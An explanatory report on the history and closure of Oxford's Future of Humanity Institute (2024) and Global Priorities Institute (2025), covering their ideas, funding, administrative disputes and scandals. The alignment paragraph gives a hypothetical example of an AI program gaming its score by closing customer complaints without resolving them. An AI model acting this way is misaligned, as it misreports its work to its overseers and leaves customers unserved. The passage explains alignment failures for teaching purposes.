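# Oxford philosophy of AI risk after the closure of the Future of Humanity Institute and the Global Priorities Institute

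## What were the two Oxford institutes, and what did they study?

The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) and the Global Priorities Institute (GPI) were research institutes in the Faculty of Philosophy at the University of Oxford. FHI ran from 2005 to 2024, and GPI from 2018 to 2025. Together they did much of the early academic work on human extinction, on how much the far future should count in moral decisions, and on the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence. FHI closed after a hiring and fundraising freeze that lasted several years, and GPI closed fifteen months later. Three other Oxford bodies still work on the ethics of AI: the Institute for Ethics in AI, the Uehiro Oxford Institute and the Oxford Internet Institute.

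### The ideas they worked with

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. A pandemic that killed everyone would be an existential catastrophe. So would a worldwide tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow, even if it killed few people. A war that killed a billion people but left the survivors able to rebuild would not count. Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who founded FHI, wrote about such risks in 2002. In *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (2024), Anders Sandberg, a long-serving FHI researcher, credits the institute with making the study of these risks systematic. He warns readers that his history is neither unbiased nor complete.

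Much of the reasoning about these risks uses expected value. The expected value of a choice is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. A programme with one chance in a thousand of saving a million lives has an expected value of 1,000 lives, so on this measure it beats a programme that is certain to save 900, even though it will almost certainly save nobody. Philosophers disagree about whether to choose by expected value when the chance of success is so small, and GPI's researchers were on both sides. The publications in the institute's *History of GPI* include Hayden Wilkinson's *In Defence of Fanaticism* and Christian Tarsney's *Expected Value, to a Point*.

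Longtermism is the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority. A longtermist choosing where to bury nuclear waste would give real weight to a leak that might poison people five thousand years from now. Strong longtermism is the view that the long-run future is the most important priority in the decisions that matter most today. Bostrom's 2003 paper *Astronomical Waste* was an early step towards it. *Astronomical Waste* argues that the universe holds enough resources to support an immense number of good lives. Each year of delay in using those resources forfeits a small share of those lives, while extinction would forfeit all of them. Someone who wants the largest total of good should therefore care more about surviving than about hurrying.

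Effective altruism is a movement that uses evidence and argument to find out how to do the most good, and acts on the results. Its standard example comes from Toby Ord, an FHI philosopher who developed the movement's ideas in Oxford with William MacAskill. Ord showed that some health programmes in poor countries do many times more good per pound than others, so a donor who chooses carelessly could lose 99% of the good a donation might have done. Sandberg writes that effective altruists took the idea of existential risk from FHI and in turn influenced FHI's choice of research topics.

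Alignment means making an AI system's aims and behaviour match what its developers or users intend, or what is right. Suppose a firm trains a program to handle customer complaints and scores it on how many it closes. The program could learn to get a high score by closing complaints without resolving them, which is not what the firm wanted. Researchers at FHI worried about the same kind of failure in systems far more capable than their makers.

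### The Future of Humanity Institute

Bostrom founded FHI in 2005 as a three-year project. James Martin, a computing writer and entrepreneur, funded it through what is now the Oxford Martin School. The school gave £1.3 million between 2006 and 2012 and a further £1.2 million for work on future technology. On its first website, FHI said it aimed to become "humanity's best effort at understanding and evaluating its own long-term prospects". It had three salaried researchers besides the director.

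FHI's early work was mainly on subjects other than AI. Its first big project, funded by the European Union, was on the ethics of human enhancement, the use of drugs or other technology to improve human abilities. A 2008 conference and book on global catastrophic risks followed. In 2009 Bostrom began a book on existential risk, whose chapter on AI grew into *Superintelligence* (2014), a bestseller on what might happen if machines exceeded human intelligence. FHI hired its first technical AI safety researchers, Stuart Armstrong and Daniel Dewey, in 2011 and 2012. In 2017 Allan Dafoe set up a programme on AI governance, the study of how institutions and laws should handle AI, and it grew into FHI's largest team. Other groups worked on biological risks and, towards the end, on digital minds, possible AI systems with experiences, interests or moral standing.

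The staff of the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) came from philosophy, computer science, mathematics and economics. On its closing web page, FHI describes an attempt to shield them from "ordinary academic pressures". In practice, they held few planning meetings, argued often at whiteboards, and cared little about credentials or staying within one discipline. FHI tried to find a neglected question early, show that progress was possible, attract other people to it and then move on. Most researchers had contracts of two or three years. Sandberg estimates that FHI offered an extension to perhaps 30% of them, and defends the practice as the only way to take a chance on unusual people in a university that almost never dismisses anyone.

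Between November 2005 and July 2007, FHI produced 40 journal papers and 43 articles and book chapters. Sandberg concedes that part of this output served the terms of grants more than the institute's own purposes, because FHI then had to take what funding it could get. Later funding let FHI act on its preference for useful new ideas over journal papers, above all the £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018 from Open Philanthropy, an American grantmaker with close ties to effective altruism. The donation behind the 2018 grant was the largest the Faculty of Philosophy had ever received. At its peak, just before the pandemic, FHI had about 40 staff.

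### The Global Priorities Institute

GPI began work in 2018 under the philosopher Hilary Greaves. Open Philanthropy gave more than £2 million to set it up, according to the University of Oxford's *New Global Priorities Institute opens*. Two private donors, Luke Ding and Shamil Chandaria, committed about £1 million each. Ding's money secured the posts of Greaves, MacAskill and a third philosopher, Andreas Mogensen.

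The Global Priorities Institute worked on global priorities research, which *GPI's research agenda* defined as the study of how people who want to do the most good should use their limited resources. The field includes AI, but also animal welfare, population ethics (how to compare futures with different numbers of people), charitable giving and the economics of growth.

GPI differed from FHI mainly in its audience. Its founders believed that effectiveness would not guide decisions widely until academics took the subject seriously, and in an early agenda GPI called more attention within academia a "prerequisite". GPI told applicants that a paper can do good directly, by reaching people who make decisions, or indirectly, by drawing other academics to the problem. It said academic prestige matters only for the second route, where it is "critically important". GPI therefore judged each project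 by how far it advanced a crucial question and how likely it was to draw in other academics. An excellent paper that merely added to an existing literature was a low priority.

That made peer-reviewed journals in philosophy and economics the natural outlet. GPI also ran a working paper series, twenty academic workshops and a training programme that sent young economists on to universities such as Stanford, Chicago and MIT. The institute was not committed to one conclusion. While at GPI, David Thorstad published *Against the Singularity Hypothesis*, which criticises the idea that AI will improve itself at an explosive rate, and other papers disputing standard estimates of the value of preventing extinction. His colleague Elliott Thornley worked on how to design an AI agent that would let people switch it off.

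The economist Eva Vivalt, on leave from the University of Toronto, succeeded Greaves as director. Her plans, set out in *Current plans as the incoming director of the Global Priorities Institute*, included more empirical research, a larger network of economists and an expansion into psychology. GPI was still looking into whether it could contribute usefully on AI. By November 2024, when GPI issued its last research agendas, the philosophy agenda had a section on the risks and opportunities of advanced AI, and another agenda featured digital minds prominently.

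From 2021 the two institutes had offices in the same building, Trajan House. MacAskill of GPI and Ord of FHI also wrote a book together on moral uncertainty, the problem of how to act when unsure which moral theory is right.

### How Oxford works

Both institutes belonged to a larger body that could overrule them. FHI and GPI answered to the Faculty of Philosophy, and through it to the Humanities Division. An Oxford faculty covers one subject, such as philosophy; some subjects have a department instead, at the same level. Above the faculties and departments are four divisions: Humanities, Social Sciences, Medical Sciences, and Mathematical, Physical and Life Sciences. Faculty boards report to divisional boards, and the University of Oxford's *Organisational structure* gives the divisions "considerable authority" over academic policy, finance and planning. The colleges elect fellows and teach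 undergraduates, but they are legally independent, with their own endowments, and the two institutes did not answer to them.

Most of the institutes' researchers did not hold permanent posts. In *Global Priorities Institute* (2018), Open Philanthropy described its first grant to GPI and listed three early-career fellows without tenure and two operations staff. Such posts typically have an end date, usually because they depend on a grant. The University of Oxford's *Managing and ending fixed-term contracts* allows a fixed term where the work depends on an outside research grant and is not expected to continue after the funding ends. At least four months before the end date, the department must consider whether it can extend the contract or find an alternative. If it cannot, it must consult the employee at least three months before the end date and confirm the expiry a month before. Employees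 with at least two years' service can get help finding another Oxford job and, if the post is redundant, a payment. A faculty can therefore close a research group by letting its contracts run out, without dismissing anyone for poor work.

In Humanities, a faculty needs the Divisional Board's consent to create or refill an academic post, but the University of Oxford's *Academic Appointments* exempts research posts with outside funding, for which the faculty normally decides. During the pandemic, the University of Oxford's *Recruitment freeze and Redeployment Protocol* (2020) suspended most hiring for posts on the University's own budget from 21 April 2020, but let departments decide on all but the most senior grant-funded research posts. Under the protocol, administrative posts needed approval from the division or a central panel even if they had outside funding.

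The University told the student newspaper Cherwell (2025) that a central committee reviews all significant new funders, gifts and grants. A donor who pays for an academic post can't choose who fills it, because under the University of Oxford's *Donor Charter* the University keeps the right to nominate candidates and run the selection. So an institute with a willing funder still needed the faculty's cooperation to hire staff.

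The three surviving bodies occupy different places in this structure. The Institute for Ethics in AI, which began with a gift from the financier Stephen A. Schwarzman, is part of the Faculty of Philosophy, as FHI and GPI were, according to the University of Oxford's *Institute for Ethics in AI*. The Uehiro Oxford Institute, which succeeded a practical ethics centre that once shared offices with FHI, is in the Humanities Division. It has strong links with the faculty, according to a University announcement that Currier reposted in *Oxford University launches new institute to tackle contemporary ethical issues*. The Oxford Internet Institute is a department in the Social Sciences Division and does not report to the Faculty of Philosophy.

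### Timeline, 2003 to 2026

- 2003: The Oxford Uehiro Centre for Practical Ethics opens. Bostrom publishes *Astronomical Waste*.
- 2005: Bostrom founds FHI.
- 2008: FHI holds its conference on global catastrophic risks.
- January 2011: FHI holds its first conference devoted to AI.
- 2014: Bostrom publishes *Superintelligence*.
- 2017: FHI launches its Governance of AI Program.
- 2018: GPI starts work in January, and the University announces its opening in April. Open Philanthropy makes its £13.3 million grant to FHI.
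- June 2019: The University announces the Institute for Ethics in AI.
- 2020: Ord publishes *The Precipice*, a book on existential risk for general readers. The Faculty of Philosophy freezes FHI's hiring and fundraising.
- 2021: The Institute for Ethics in AI launches in February. FHI's AI governance team leaves the University and becomes the independent Centre for the Governance of AI.
- Late 2023: The faculty announces that it will not renew the contracts of FHI's remaining staff.
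- 2024: FHI closes on 16 April. The Uehiro Oxford Institute replaces the Uehiro Centre. GPI issues its last research agendas in November.
- July 2025: GPI closes at the end of the month.
- 2026: The Institute for Ethics in AI, the Uehiro Oxford Institute and the Oxford Internet Institute continue to work on the ethics of AI.

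## Why did Oxford close the Future of Humanity Institute?

The Faculty of Philosophy stopped FHI from hiring and raising money in 2020, and in late 2023 it decided not to renew the contracts of the remaining staff. It has not explained why. Nearly all the detailed testimony comes from people who worked at FHI. Much of it was published by the journalist Tom Ough in *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, a magazine article that Ough expanded into a chapter of *The Anti-Catastrophe League* (2025). Chris Timpson, who became chair of the faculty in 2018, chose not to comment, and the University answered a detailed list of questions with a short statement it had already issued. Ough discloses that the magazine takes money from Open Philanthropy, FHI's largest funder. The record is therefore lopsided, though less so because FHI's former staff disagree with one another and several of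 them put part of the blame on FHI.

### A grant tied to hiring

Some of FHI's early funding required it to do specific research. Between 2013 and 2016, the reinsurance company Amlin paid £0.9 million for research on whether insurers who all rely on the same imperfect catastrophe models could fail together. Sandberg calls the work useful but not a natural fit. Open Philanthropy's large grants of 2017 and 2018 had no such requirement.

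The 2018 grant had one condition that proved very important. FHI could use the whole sum only if the faculty put a large number of people through Oxford's appointment procedures. According to the Oxford Martin School's *£13.3m boost for Oxford’s Future of Humanity Institute* (2018), the donation was worth "up to" £13.3 million. The donors committed £6 million up front and earmarked further money for recruiting staff. Open Philanthropy made the last part of the award conditional on successful hiring. The largest shares were for biosecurity and AI governance researchers and for the Research Scholars Programme, in which junior researchers spent two years at FHI under the mathematician Owen Cotton-Barratt.

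Sandberg writes that much of the grant went unspent because the faculty had too little administrative capacity for hiring and then froze hiring altogether.

FHI still grew to about 40 people. By then, Ough writes, it was larger than the faculty that housed it and employed many more non-philosophers than philosophers. Small transactions could take a great deal of work. Carrick Flynn, an FHI administrator, had to read and write 308 emails to get one small grant into FHI's account, after both the funder and the University had approved it. FHI's staff jokingly used this amount of work as a unit of labour, "the Oxford". Flynn, posting online as carrickflynn, confirms that the number is literal.

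FHI could also lose a project to delays of this kind. During the first wave of Covid-19, the researcher Jan Kulveit led a team that forecast the spread of the disease, and a philanthropic funder offered money to extend the forecasts to the whole world. The University found the grant too difficult to accept, partly because Kulveit would have used it to hire outside software engineers. The extension never went ahead.

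FHI's staff had anticipated trouble in 2019, when they held an exercise on threats to their institute's survival. Everyone added ideas to a shared document and voted on them. One participant told Ough that many people had suggested some version of "administrative headwinds", and that the suggestions included a hiring freeze.

### The freeze

In late 2020, FHI learned that it could not take on new staff or research scholars or raise new money. Ough writes that the University imposed the freeze, but Sandberg and FHI's closing web page attribute it to the faculty. Every former employee Ough interviewed believed the freeze was meant to throttle FHI's work.

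The pandemic is a poor explanation for FHI's hiring freeze, because Oxford's general hiring restrictions of that April spared most research posts with outside funding, and FHI had plenty of it. A researcher who started at FHI in October 2021 reported that GPI, which shared FHI's faculty, offices and some of its funders, was still recruiting long after FHI had to stop. Ough says FHI could occasionally hire during the freeze when somebody negotiated an exception.

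The faculty's ban on hiring was especially damaging because FHI ran on short contracts. FHI usually extended about 30% of them, and at that rate an institute of 40 people that couldn't replace anyone would have roughly 12 left after three years. Sandberg writes in his personal essay *Thoughts at the End of an Era* (2024) that the short contracts "really bit us once we could not hire". FHI had relied on turnover to bring in unusual people, but under the ban turnover only made it smaller. FHI's largest team, on AI governance, left the University in 2021, which sped up the decline.

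Funding was still available to FHI. Open Philanthropy lists a grant of $3.1 million in 2021 for the Research Scholars Programme, which could not take on new scholars. It gave a further $400,000 towards FHI's administrative and operating costs through Effective Ventures Foundation UK, a charity outside the University. Longterm Wiki's *Future of Humanity Institute* dates this second grant to November 2021.

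FHI also tried to bypass the faculty by asking Open Philanthropy to press Oxford's vice-chancellor, who runs the University, to give it more autonomy. Staff told Ough that this was badly received. That may be because a donor was now lobbying the vice-chancellor about how a faculty should manage its own institute.

Cotton-Barratt resigned in August 2021. In a letter to Bostrom, which he also sent to FHI's staff and some of its allies, he praised Bostrom's intellectual leadership but criticised his management. He wrote that Bostrom delegated badly, put little effort into communicating with staff, and had harmed the institute by putting his own research ahead of its relationship with the University. The letter reached the faculty, though Cotton-Barratt did not send it there. Bostrom told Ough that it was well meant but "set us back administratively by about a year". The letter can't have caused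 the freeze, which had begun the year before, but it gave the faculty a senior insider's word that Bostrom had neglected the relationship.

The researcher who joined in October 2021 also recalled that the faculty formally reviewed FHI in early 2022, but never heard the outcome. Tanya Singh, who had held several senior operations jobs and sometimes worked 22 hours a day, left that June. FHI's headcount was back to what it had been when she arrived in 2017, and the faculty replaced her with a part-time administrator. Flynn calls Singh a hero but warns people against copying her, because the sacrifices of FHI's operations staff did lasting damage to their health, their families and in some cases their careers.

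### FTX and the 1996 email

For a few months in 2022, it seemed that a new patron might change FHI's prospects. Sam Bankman-Fried, a supporter of effective altruism, had made a fortune from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and planned to give large sums to longtermist causes. People from Trajan House, including FHI staff, travelled back and forth to the Bahamas, where he and his allies were planning the donations. Toby Ord was apparently one of the few who were reluctant to get involved. It isn't clear how much the money would have helped FHI if it had arrived, since the freeze was still in force.

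FTX collapsed in November 2022, and a jury later convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud. The collapse damaged reputations in Oxford. FHI shared a building with the Centre for Effective Altruism, one of the movement's main organisations, and Bankman-Fried was a friend of MacAskill, as Cherwell's *Institute accused of ‘eugenics on steroids’ shut down by Oxford University* noted. Ough can only guess how the faculty's philosophers reacted to the news.

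Two months later, Bostrom himself became the subject of a scandal. In 1996, when he was 23, he had emailed the Extropians, a mailing list for people interested in radical future technology, during a discussion of offensive ways of speaking. He wrote that black people are less intelligent than white people, said he thought this was true, and used a racial slur to describe how most people would hear the remark. In January 2023 he learned that somebody was searching the list's archive, and on 9 January he published the email in *Apology for an Old Email*. He called it disgusting, repudiated it completely, and said he had apologised within 24 hours of sending it.

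Bostrom's apology drew further criticism. He wrote that the question of whether genes contribute to differences in ability between groups was outside his expertise and that he would leave the debate to others. Critics including Émile Torres, a former longtermist who had found the email, took the email and the apology together as evidence that eugenics lay behind longtermism. Some FHI staff also disapproved of the apology, and one alumnus described it to Ough as "insensitive".

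The University told Cherwell that it condemned Bostrom's views "in the strongest terms possible" and that it was investigating together with the faculty. It suspended him and barred him from contacting colleagues or doing any work for FHI during the inquiry. His staff wanted to know what would happen to the institute, but Ough heard that the University would not discuss it with them because such questions were for the director, who was suspended.

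The inquiry ended on 10 August 2023. According to an extract that Bostrom later added to his apology, the University told him that "we do not consider you to be a racist" and that it believed the apology was sincere. He returned to an institute that had lacked a functioning director for months.

### Failed rescues and the closure

FHI's senior staff looked for solutions during these years. They considered keeping Bostrom in charge of research and having a chief executive manage the institute, which would have met Cotton-Barratt's main complaint. They also considered joining one of the colleges, or leaving the University as the governance team had done, but many of them were reluctant to give up the connection with Oxford. They got as far as discussing a transfer with the physicists. FHI staff suspected the Faculty of Philosophy of sabotaging that plan, but Ough gives no other evidence that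 it did. Bostrom now wishes he had "pulled the plug" in 2019 or 2020, when, by his account, new rules and procedures were already slowing the institute's work.

In late 2023 the faculty announced that it would not renew the remaining contracts. Lewis Hammond, an AI researcher who had been at FHI since 2019, learned of the closure in March 2024, when a University IT worker told him he would have to return his computer. FHI closed on 16 April. Bostrom, who had expected the faculty to let the institute "bleed out", told Ough that the end came as a relief.

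Oxford gave no reason for closing FHI in its short public statements to The Oxford Times and Cherwell. A spokesperson told The Oxford Times that "we regularly consider the best structures for conducting our academic research", and "after such consideration, the decision was made to close" FHI. The University recognised FHI's "important contribution to this emerging field" and thought researchers elsewhere in Oxford were likely to continue it. In the statement to Cherwell, it called the decision "difficult" and thanked the research team.

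### What explains the freeze and the closure?

In his final report, Sandberg blames "a gradual suffocation by Faculty bureaucracy". Bostrom spoke of "a pressure to conform" and "a death by bureaucracy" in a statement to the Guardian that The Oxford Times repeated. Flynn was blunter: "FHI died because Oxford killed it." The 308 emails and Kulveit's lost grant are good evidence that the faculty was slow and frustrating to work with, but they don't explain the freeze. The faculty forbade hiring rather than just delaying it, and GPI managed to hire under the same procedures. Something about FHI in particular must have led the faculty to act.

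Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who arrived in 2011 and spent four years helping to run FHI, thinks its own conduct was a large part of the reason Oxford closed it. He wrote that in his time FHI "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". When he started, FHI's staff regarded the faculty's head of administration as a petty tyrant. Ó hÉigeartaigh began meeting the administrator monthly to go through FHI's plans, and found that nearly all of them were possible if FHI followed a procedure it had been ignoring or told somebody in advance. Before long the administrator was working overtime to help FHI meet its deadlines. Ó hÉigeartaigh complains that Bostrom fought the University over trivial things, even fonts and expensive cups, and so used up goodwill he needed to defend FHI's intellectual independence.

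Ough heard similar stories. Staff got into trouble for using Gmail instead of the University's email system and for travelling without risk assessments. FHI once bought a SIM card for a visitor and forgot to cancel it, and the faculty ended up paying the monthly bill. Incidents this small wouldn't explain the closure on their own, but years of them would make a faculty less willing to take on the risk and paperwork of dozens of new appointments.

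Ó hÉigeartaigh's first-hand evidence is mostly about the years before FHI's rapid growth, and he accepts that by the end relations may have been too bad for monthly meetings to mend. Flynn, who spent three and a half years at FHI, divides the blame differently but says that people should take Ó hÉigeartaigh's view seriously. Sandberg complains about the faculty but concedes that FHI put too little effort into university politics to build a stable relationship with it. He adds that FHI made serious mistakes in its messages to other parts of Oxford because it misjudged how they would sound, and that it was too slow to replace its informal habits with a proper structure as it grew. Because Sandberg and Cotton-Barratt both admired FHI, their admission that it neglected the relationship is more credible than the staff's guesses about the faculty's motives.

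Niel Bowerman, FHI's assistant director from 2015 to 2017, points to a deeper difference over what counts as good research. The faculty's "currency", he told Ough, was peer-reviewed papers in prestigious journals that other academics cite, while FHI's was "cool ideas that could improve the world". The two also hired differently. Bostrom says the faculty thinks in terms of permanent subjects, so when a specialist in ancient philosophy retires after 40 years, it looks for another. FHI wanted to hire for whatever question looked most important at the time. Sandberg says FHI found it nearly impossible to appoint senior people from outside philosophy.

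That difference was there from the start, so it doesn't explain by itself why the faculty acted in 2020. FHI's funding may help explain the timing. While FHI was poor, it had to produce work that academics would recognise, and members of the faculty on its appointment panels wanted candidates who could do the same. After 2017 it had enough money to stop. It became less like a philosophy department while growing into a much bigger part of the faculty. An academic from another department told Ough that the faculty's philosophers "didn't have much regard for it". Some people inside FHI also had doubts. Carla Cremer, a former research scholar, told Ough that a good part of FHI's research was of low quality, and that Bostrom's autocratic leadership kept the institute from noticing that things were going wrong.

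The comparison with GPI fits Bowerman's explanation, because GPI aimed to publish in mainstream philosophy and economics journals. Ough calls it "less zany" and easier for academics to recognise. But GPI also had a different director and a different relationship with the faculty, so the comparison can't separate the effects of FHI's paperwork and its type of research on the decision to close it. It shows only that in 2021 the faculty was willing to let an institute funded by effective altruists hire people to think about the far future.

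Scandal is unlikely to have caused the freeze, although many outsiders assumed it had caused FHI's closure. The freeze came about two years before FTX collapsed and before anyone outside the Extropians was discussing Bostrom's email. By mid-2022 FHI had already lost most of the people it had gained since 2017. Scandal could still have influenced the decision not to renew the last contracts, which the faculty announced within months of the end of the inquiry. Bostrom says that when he asked, the University told him the email had played no part. Oxford has not contradicted him, but it had just accepted his apology and would have had good reason to give that answer whether or not it was true. Whatever the University's motives, the suspension did harm FHI, because it removed the only person who could negotiate for the institute during a year when it badly needed a deal.

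According to Bostrom, the University gave as its reason that it lacked the operational bandwidth to manage FHI. This is believable for 2020, when FHI had about 40 staff and a grant that required it to hire more. Sandberg himself says that the faculty did not have the capacity for so much hiring. It is a weaker reason for closing a much smaller institute three years later, especially since Open Philanthropy had shown that it would help pay for administration. But by then FHI had lost most of the people who did its paperwork, so more of the work would have fallen on the faculty.

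Within four months of the closure, Oxford announced a Human-Centered AI Lab in the same faculty, for big-picture thinking about AI and human flourishing. Ough assumes it was meant to replace FHI, with an entirely new staff. The announcement suggests that the faculty had no objection to large questions about AI as such. It doesn't prove that lack of capacity was an excuse for closing FHI, since a new lab may need far less looking after than FHI did.

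Sandberg's summary in *Thoughts at the End of an Era* is that FHI did not fit the administrative culture around it. He compares Oxford to a coral reef full of nooks where colourful fish can hide, and FHI to a fish that grew too big for its hole. This explanation fits the dates better than any of the scandals do. FHI and the faculty had long irritated each other, but both put up with it while FHI was small. The 2018 grant would have made FHI even bigger, and two years later the faculty stopped it from growing. Only the faculty could say whether it wanted an institute of a size it could manage or wanted to be rid of FHI.

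## Why did the Global Priorities Institute close in 2025?

The Global Priorities Institute (GPI) closed at the end of July 2025. Its directors, its funders and the Faculty of Philosophy do not appear to have explained the decision publicly. In its closing statement, GPI described seven years of work and said it expected "a community of interested researchers" to continue parts of it, but did not say who decided to close the institute or why. By contrast, Oxford gave reporters a short statement when it closed FHI.

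The closure attracted little notice even among GPI's supporters. On the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's main discussion site, a user wrote in *barkbellowroar's quick takes* that they were surprised nobody had brought it up, given how much GPI had done to establish effective altruism as an academic subject. One reply called the closure a shame, but none explained why GPI closed. The useful evidence is older and indirect, mainly a funder's list of grants and an exchange on the same forum eight months before the closure.

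### GPI's funding

Open Philanthropy lists six awards to GPI, worth about $17.6 million in all. The last was in October 2023.

| Date | Amount | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|
| February 2018 | $3.1 million | Three research fellows, two operations staff, a larger office, visitors and seminars, over five years |
| April 2020 | $3.3 million | More early-career research fellows |
| June 2021 | $3.3 million | General support |
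| August 2022 | $2.3 million | General support over two years |
| February 2023 | $2.5 million | Operational costs |
| October 2023 | $3.1 million | Operational costs |

The first two awards were for growth. Open Philanthropy expected GPI to spend the 2020 money on hiring, and by January 2022 the institute had 15 full-time researchers. The two awards in 2023 were for running costs. Open Philanthropy sent the February one through Effective Ventures Foundation, a charity that had also handled some of FHI's operating money, and split the October one between that charity and the University.

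GPI had other funders besides Open Philanthropy. Ding and Chandaria had supported the institute from the start, and it kept looking for more. *Why I've come to think global priorities research is even more important than I thought*, an article that encouraged readers to donate, explained that Open Philanthropy usually won't cover an organisation's whole budget and that relying on one funder is precarious. GPI was then planning to raise about £1 million more. The article discloses that two trustees of the organisation behind it worked at GPI.

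GPI's annual spending isn't on record, so it is hard to say when its money would have run out. Open Philanthropy's last three awards to GPI came to nearly £6.5 million. Spread over the three years between August 2022 and the closure, that is about £2.2 million a year, a plausible share of the budget for an institute of GPI's size. GPI could have closed because it had spent these grants and nobody replaced them, but it could equally have closed with money left over.

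### The last year

In November 2024, a forum user called lilly commented on the Global Priorities Institute's announcement of its new research agendas, asking how GPI could afford to broaden its work. The agendas included a separate document on psychology and more material on AI and the philosophy of mind. But lilly could find no Open Philanthropy grant from the past year. GPI had also not run its Global Priorities Fellowship in 2024, and lilly had the impression that it had paused hiring postdoctoral researchers.

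Vivalt replied on 1 December. She said she had resigned as director for personal reasons, and that Adam Bales, a philosopher who had joined GPI in 2021, would be acting director "in the interim". She agreed that "the funding environment is not as free as it was previously" and that this called for "some recalibration". But she said lilly's comment was misleading because GPI's funding had never been as concentrated as the list suggested, some grants supported work many years ahead, and the listed dates were not when GPI had applied for or received the money. lilly apologised and added a correction.

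The grant dates support Vivalt on this point. When lilly wrote, 13 months had passed since the last award. Open Philanthropy had twice gone 14 months between awards, from 2020 to 2021 and from 2021 to 2022, and GPI had grown throughout. By July 2025 the gap was 21 months. Only one earlier gap had been longer, and it followed a grant meant to last five years. The list of grants is therefore better evidence of a funding problem in 2025 than it was when lilly cited it, though it can't show whether Open Philanthropy turned GPI down or GPI never asked.

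GPI's decision to skip the fellowship is weaker evidence of a shortage of money. The programme brought doctoral students to GPI over the summer. Vivalt said the main reason for skipping it was the "massive" amount of researchers' time it took, all at one time of year, and described saving money as a side benefit. GPI had also noticed that most of the benefit came from a few outstanding participants. Since a doctorate takes years, GPI could run the programme less often, choose more strictly and still reach most of the best students.

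The complaint about time is easy to believe, given the Global Priorities Institute's 2021 summer programme. According to the institute's *Update on GPI's activities and plans for 2022*, 26 outside researchers took part for four weeks, each working on a substantial piece of research in discussion with someone from GPI. There were almost two participants for every full-time researcher at the institute.

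Vivalt did not respond to the remark about postdoctoral hiring. She had said she would not correct every inaccuracy, so her silence doesn't confirm the remark.

### Money, leadership, the faculty or a finished mission?

The record partly supports the view that GPI closed for lack of money. If it did, we would expect its funders to have stopped giving and the institute to have cut back before closing. Open Philanthropy made no grant to GPI after October 2023, and GPI's director said that money was tighter. But she spoke of different decisions "on the margin", which is not how people usually describe an institute about to run out of money. No funder has said that it withdrew its support.

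The collapse of FTX might have contributed by making money scarcer across effective altruism. barkbellowroar called GPI's closure a significant change "post-FTX", without saying that the collapse had caused it. Any effect was slow, since Open Philanthropy made two of its six awards to GPI in the year after the collapse, and GPI stayed open for more than two and a half years after it.

The dates fit well with a leadership problem as the cause. Vivalt's resignation was public by December 2024, Bales took over temporarily, and GPI closed eight months later with no permanent successor in place. GPI had also come to rely on people with jobs elsewhere. Vivalt still had teaching to do in Toronto during her leave, and the economist Julian Jamison was on leave from Exeter. An institute whose director is on leave from another job has to expect to look for a new one within a few years, which is harder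 when the new director would also have to raise money. Still, GPI had survived one change of director in 2023. It is unknown whether it looked for a permanent replacement in 2025, or whether anybody turned the job down.

FHI's case suggests that hostility from the faculty would have meant a ban on hiring, a long decline and angry former staff. GPI's history was different for most of its life. In autumn 2020, as FHI's hiring freeze began, four postdoctoral researchers joined GPI and it recruited three more, who arrived between August 2021 and January 2022. Vivalt mentioned "a few hires" in AI and psychology, which were growth areas of the new agendas. If lilly was right about the pause in hiring, GPI may have imposed it on itself. The faculty might still have declined to renew contracts or appoint a new director in 2025, having closed one institute of this kind the year before. There is no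 evidence that it did, but such a decision might leave little public trace.

The last possibility is that GPI had done what it set out to do. Shortly before FHI closed, Bostrom wrote that it had "basically served out its purpose" because the kind of work it did now had much broader support. Vivalt came close to saying the same about GPI. She described its economics and psychology teams as "stubs" and said that most of the work they supported happened elsewhere, with GPI contributing ideas, meetings and discussion. She argued that because academics are tied to their own universities, a successful institute must eventually have most of its effect through outsiders. She took the amount of research at other institutions as a sign that the field had matured.

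But that was an argument for running GPI as the centre of a network, and a network still needs somebody to run it. GPI had also planned much further ahead. In its 2022 update, it said it had a reasonably clear idea of what it wanted to have helped bring about in "fifty years' time". It also called its links to disciplines beyond philosophy and economics weak, and planned a major project on forecasting the distant future. Even the closing statement says that the agendas contain many areas with "substantial room for further research". Whoever wrote that is unlikely to have thought the work was complete. They may have thought it no longer needed an institute in Oxford, which is harder to rule out.

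Tighter funding and the loss of a director together explain the timing better than the other two possibilities. A funder may hesitate to renew support for an institute without a permanent head, and good candidates may not want to lead one without secure funding. But this explanation is inferred from a few dates. A letter from Open Philanthropy declining to renew its support, or one from the faculty refusing to appoint a director, would settle much of the question, but no such letter is public.

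### What GPI left behind

GPI's last three research agendas, on philosophy, economics and psychology, are still available. They took nearly two years to write, partly because working groups tested whether topics were promising enough to include. Vivalt said that GPI could have put in much less effort if the agendas had been only for its own use. They were mainly for researchers elsewhere, and lilly thought they would help graduate students with no connection to GPI choose dissertation topics. They may therefore be more useful after the closure than an internal work plan would have been.

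The 20 academic workshops brought in many people who never worked at GPI. Three of them, held online between December 2020 and June 2021, included 118 philosophers and 61 economists from outside the institute. This network also produced *Essays on Longtermism*, which Oxford University Press published in 2025, the year GPI closed. By early 2022, GPI had been promised 33 chapters for the book, 29 of them by outside authors.

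In January 2019, GPI announced a predoctoral programme in economics, to give people research experience before they started a doctorate. GPI's closing statement lists 14 placements for the programme's alumni, nine at American universities and five in Europe. Two were at Chicago, two at the London School of Economics and one in Oxford. This is a good result for a small programme in a competitive field, but the list doesn't show how many of these economists went on to study global priorities, which was the reason for training them.

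No organisation has clearly taken GPI's place. In its closing statement, GPI invited readers to join a mailing list for news of "any future research endeavours" that continue its mission, and recommended several other groups. barkbellowroar thought that none of these groups worked directly on the philosophy of how to choose between causes. The most obvious successor was MacAskill's Forethought Foundation for Global Priorities Research, which worked closely with GPI and had offices in the same building, but it shut down in 2024, according to the EA Forum's *Forethought Foundation*. MacAskill also co-founded Forethought Research, a separate organisation that barkbellowroar describes as focused on advanced AI.

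The Uehiro Oxford Institute now continues GPI's annual philosophy lecture, according to the University of Oxford's *The Parfit Memorial Lectures*. GPI established the lecture in memory of Derek Parfit, the Oxford philosopher known for his work on obligations to future people. The two institutes organised the 2025 lecture together, and Jacob Nebel of Princeton was due to give it on 16 June, about six weeks before GPI closed. His planned topic was the procreation asymmetry, the view that it is wrong to create a miserable person but not wrong to decline to create a happy one. There is no sign yet of a 2026 lecture, so the handover may not have lasted.

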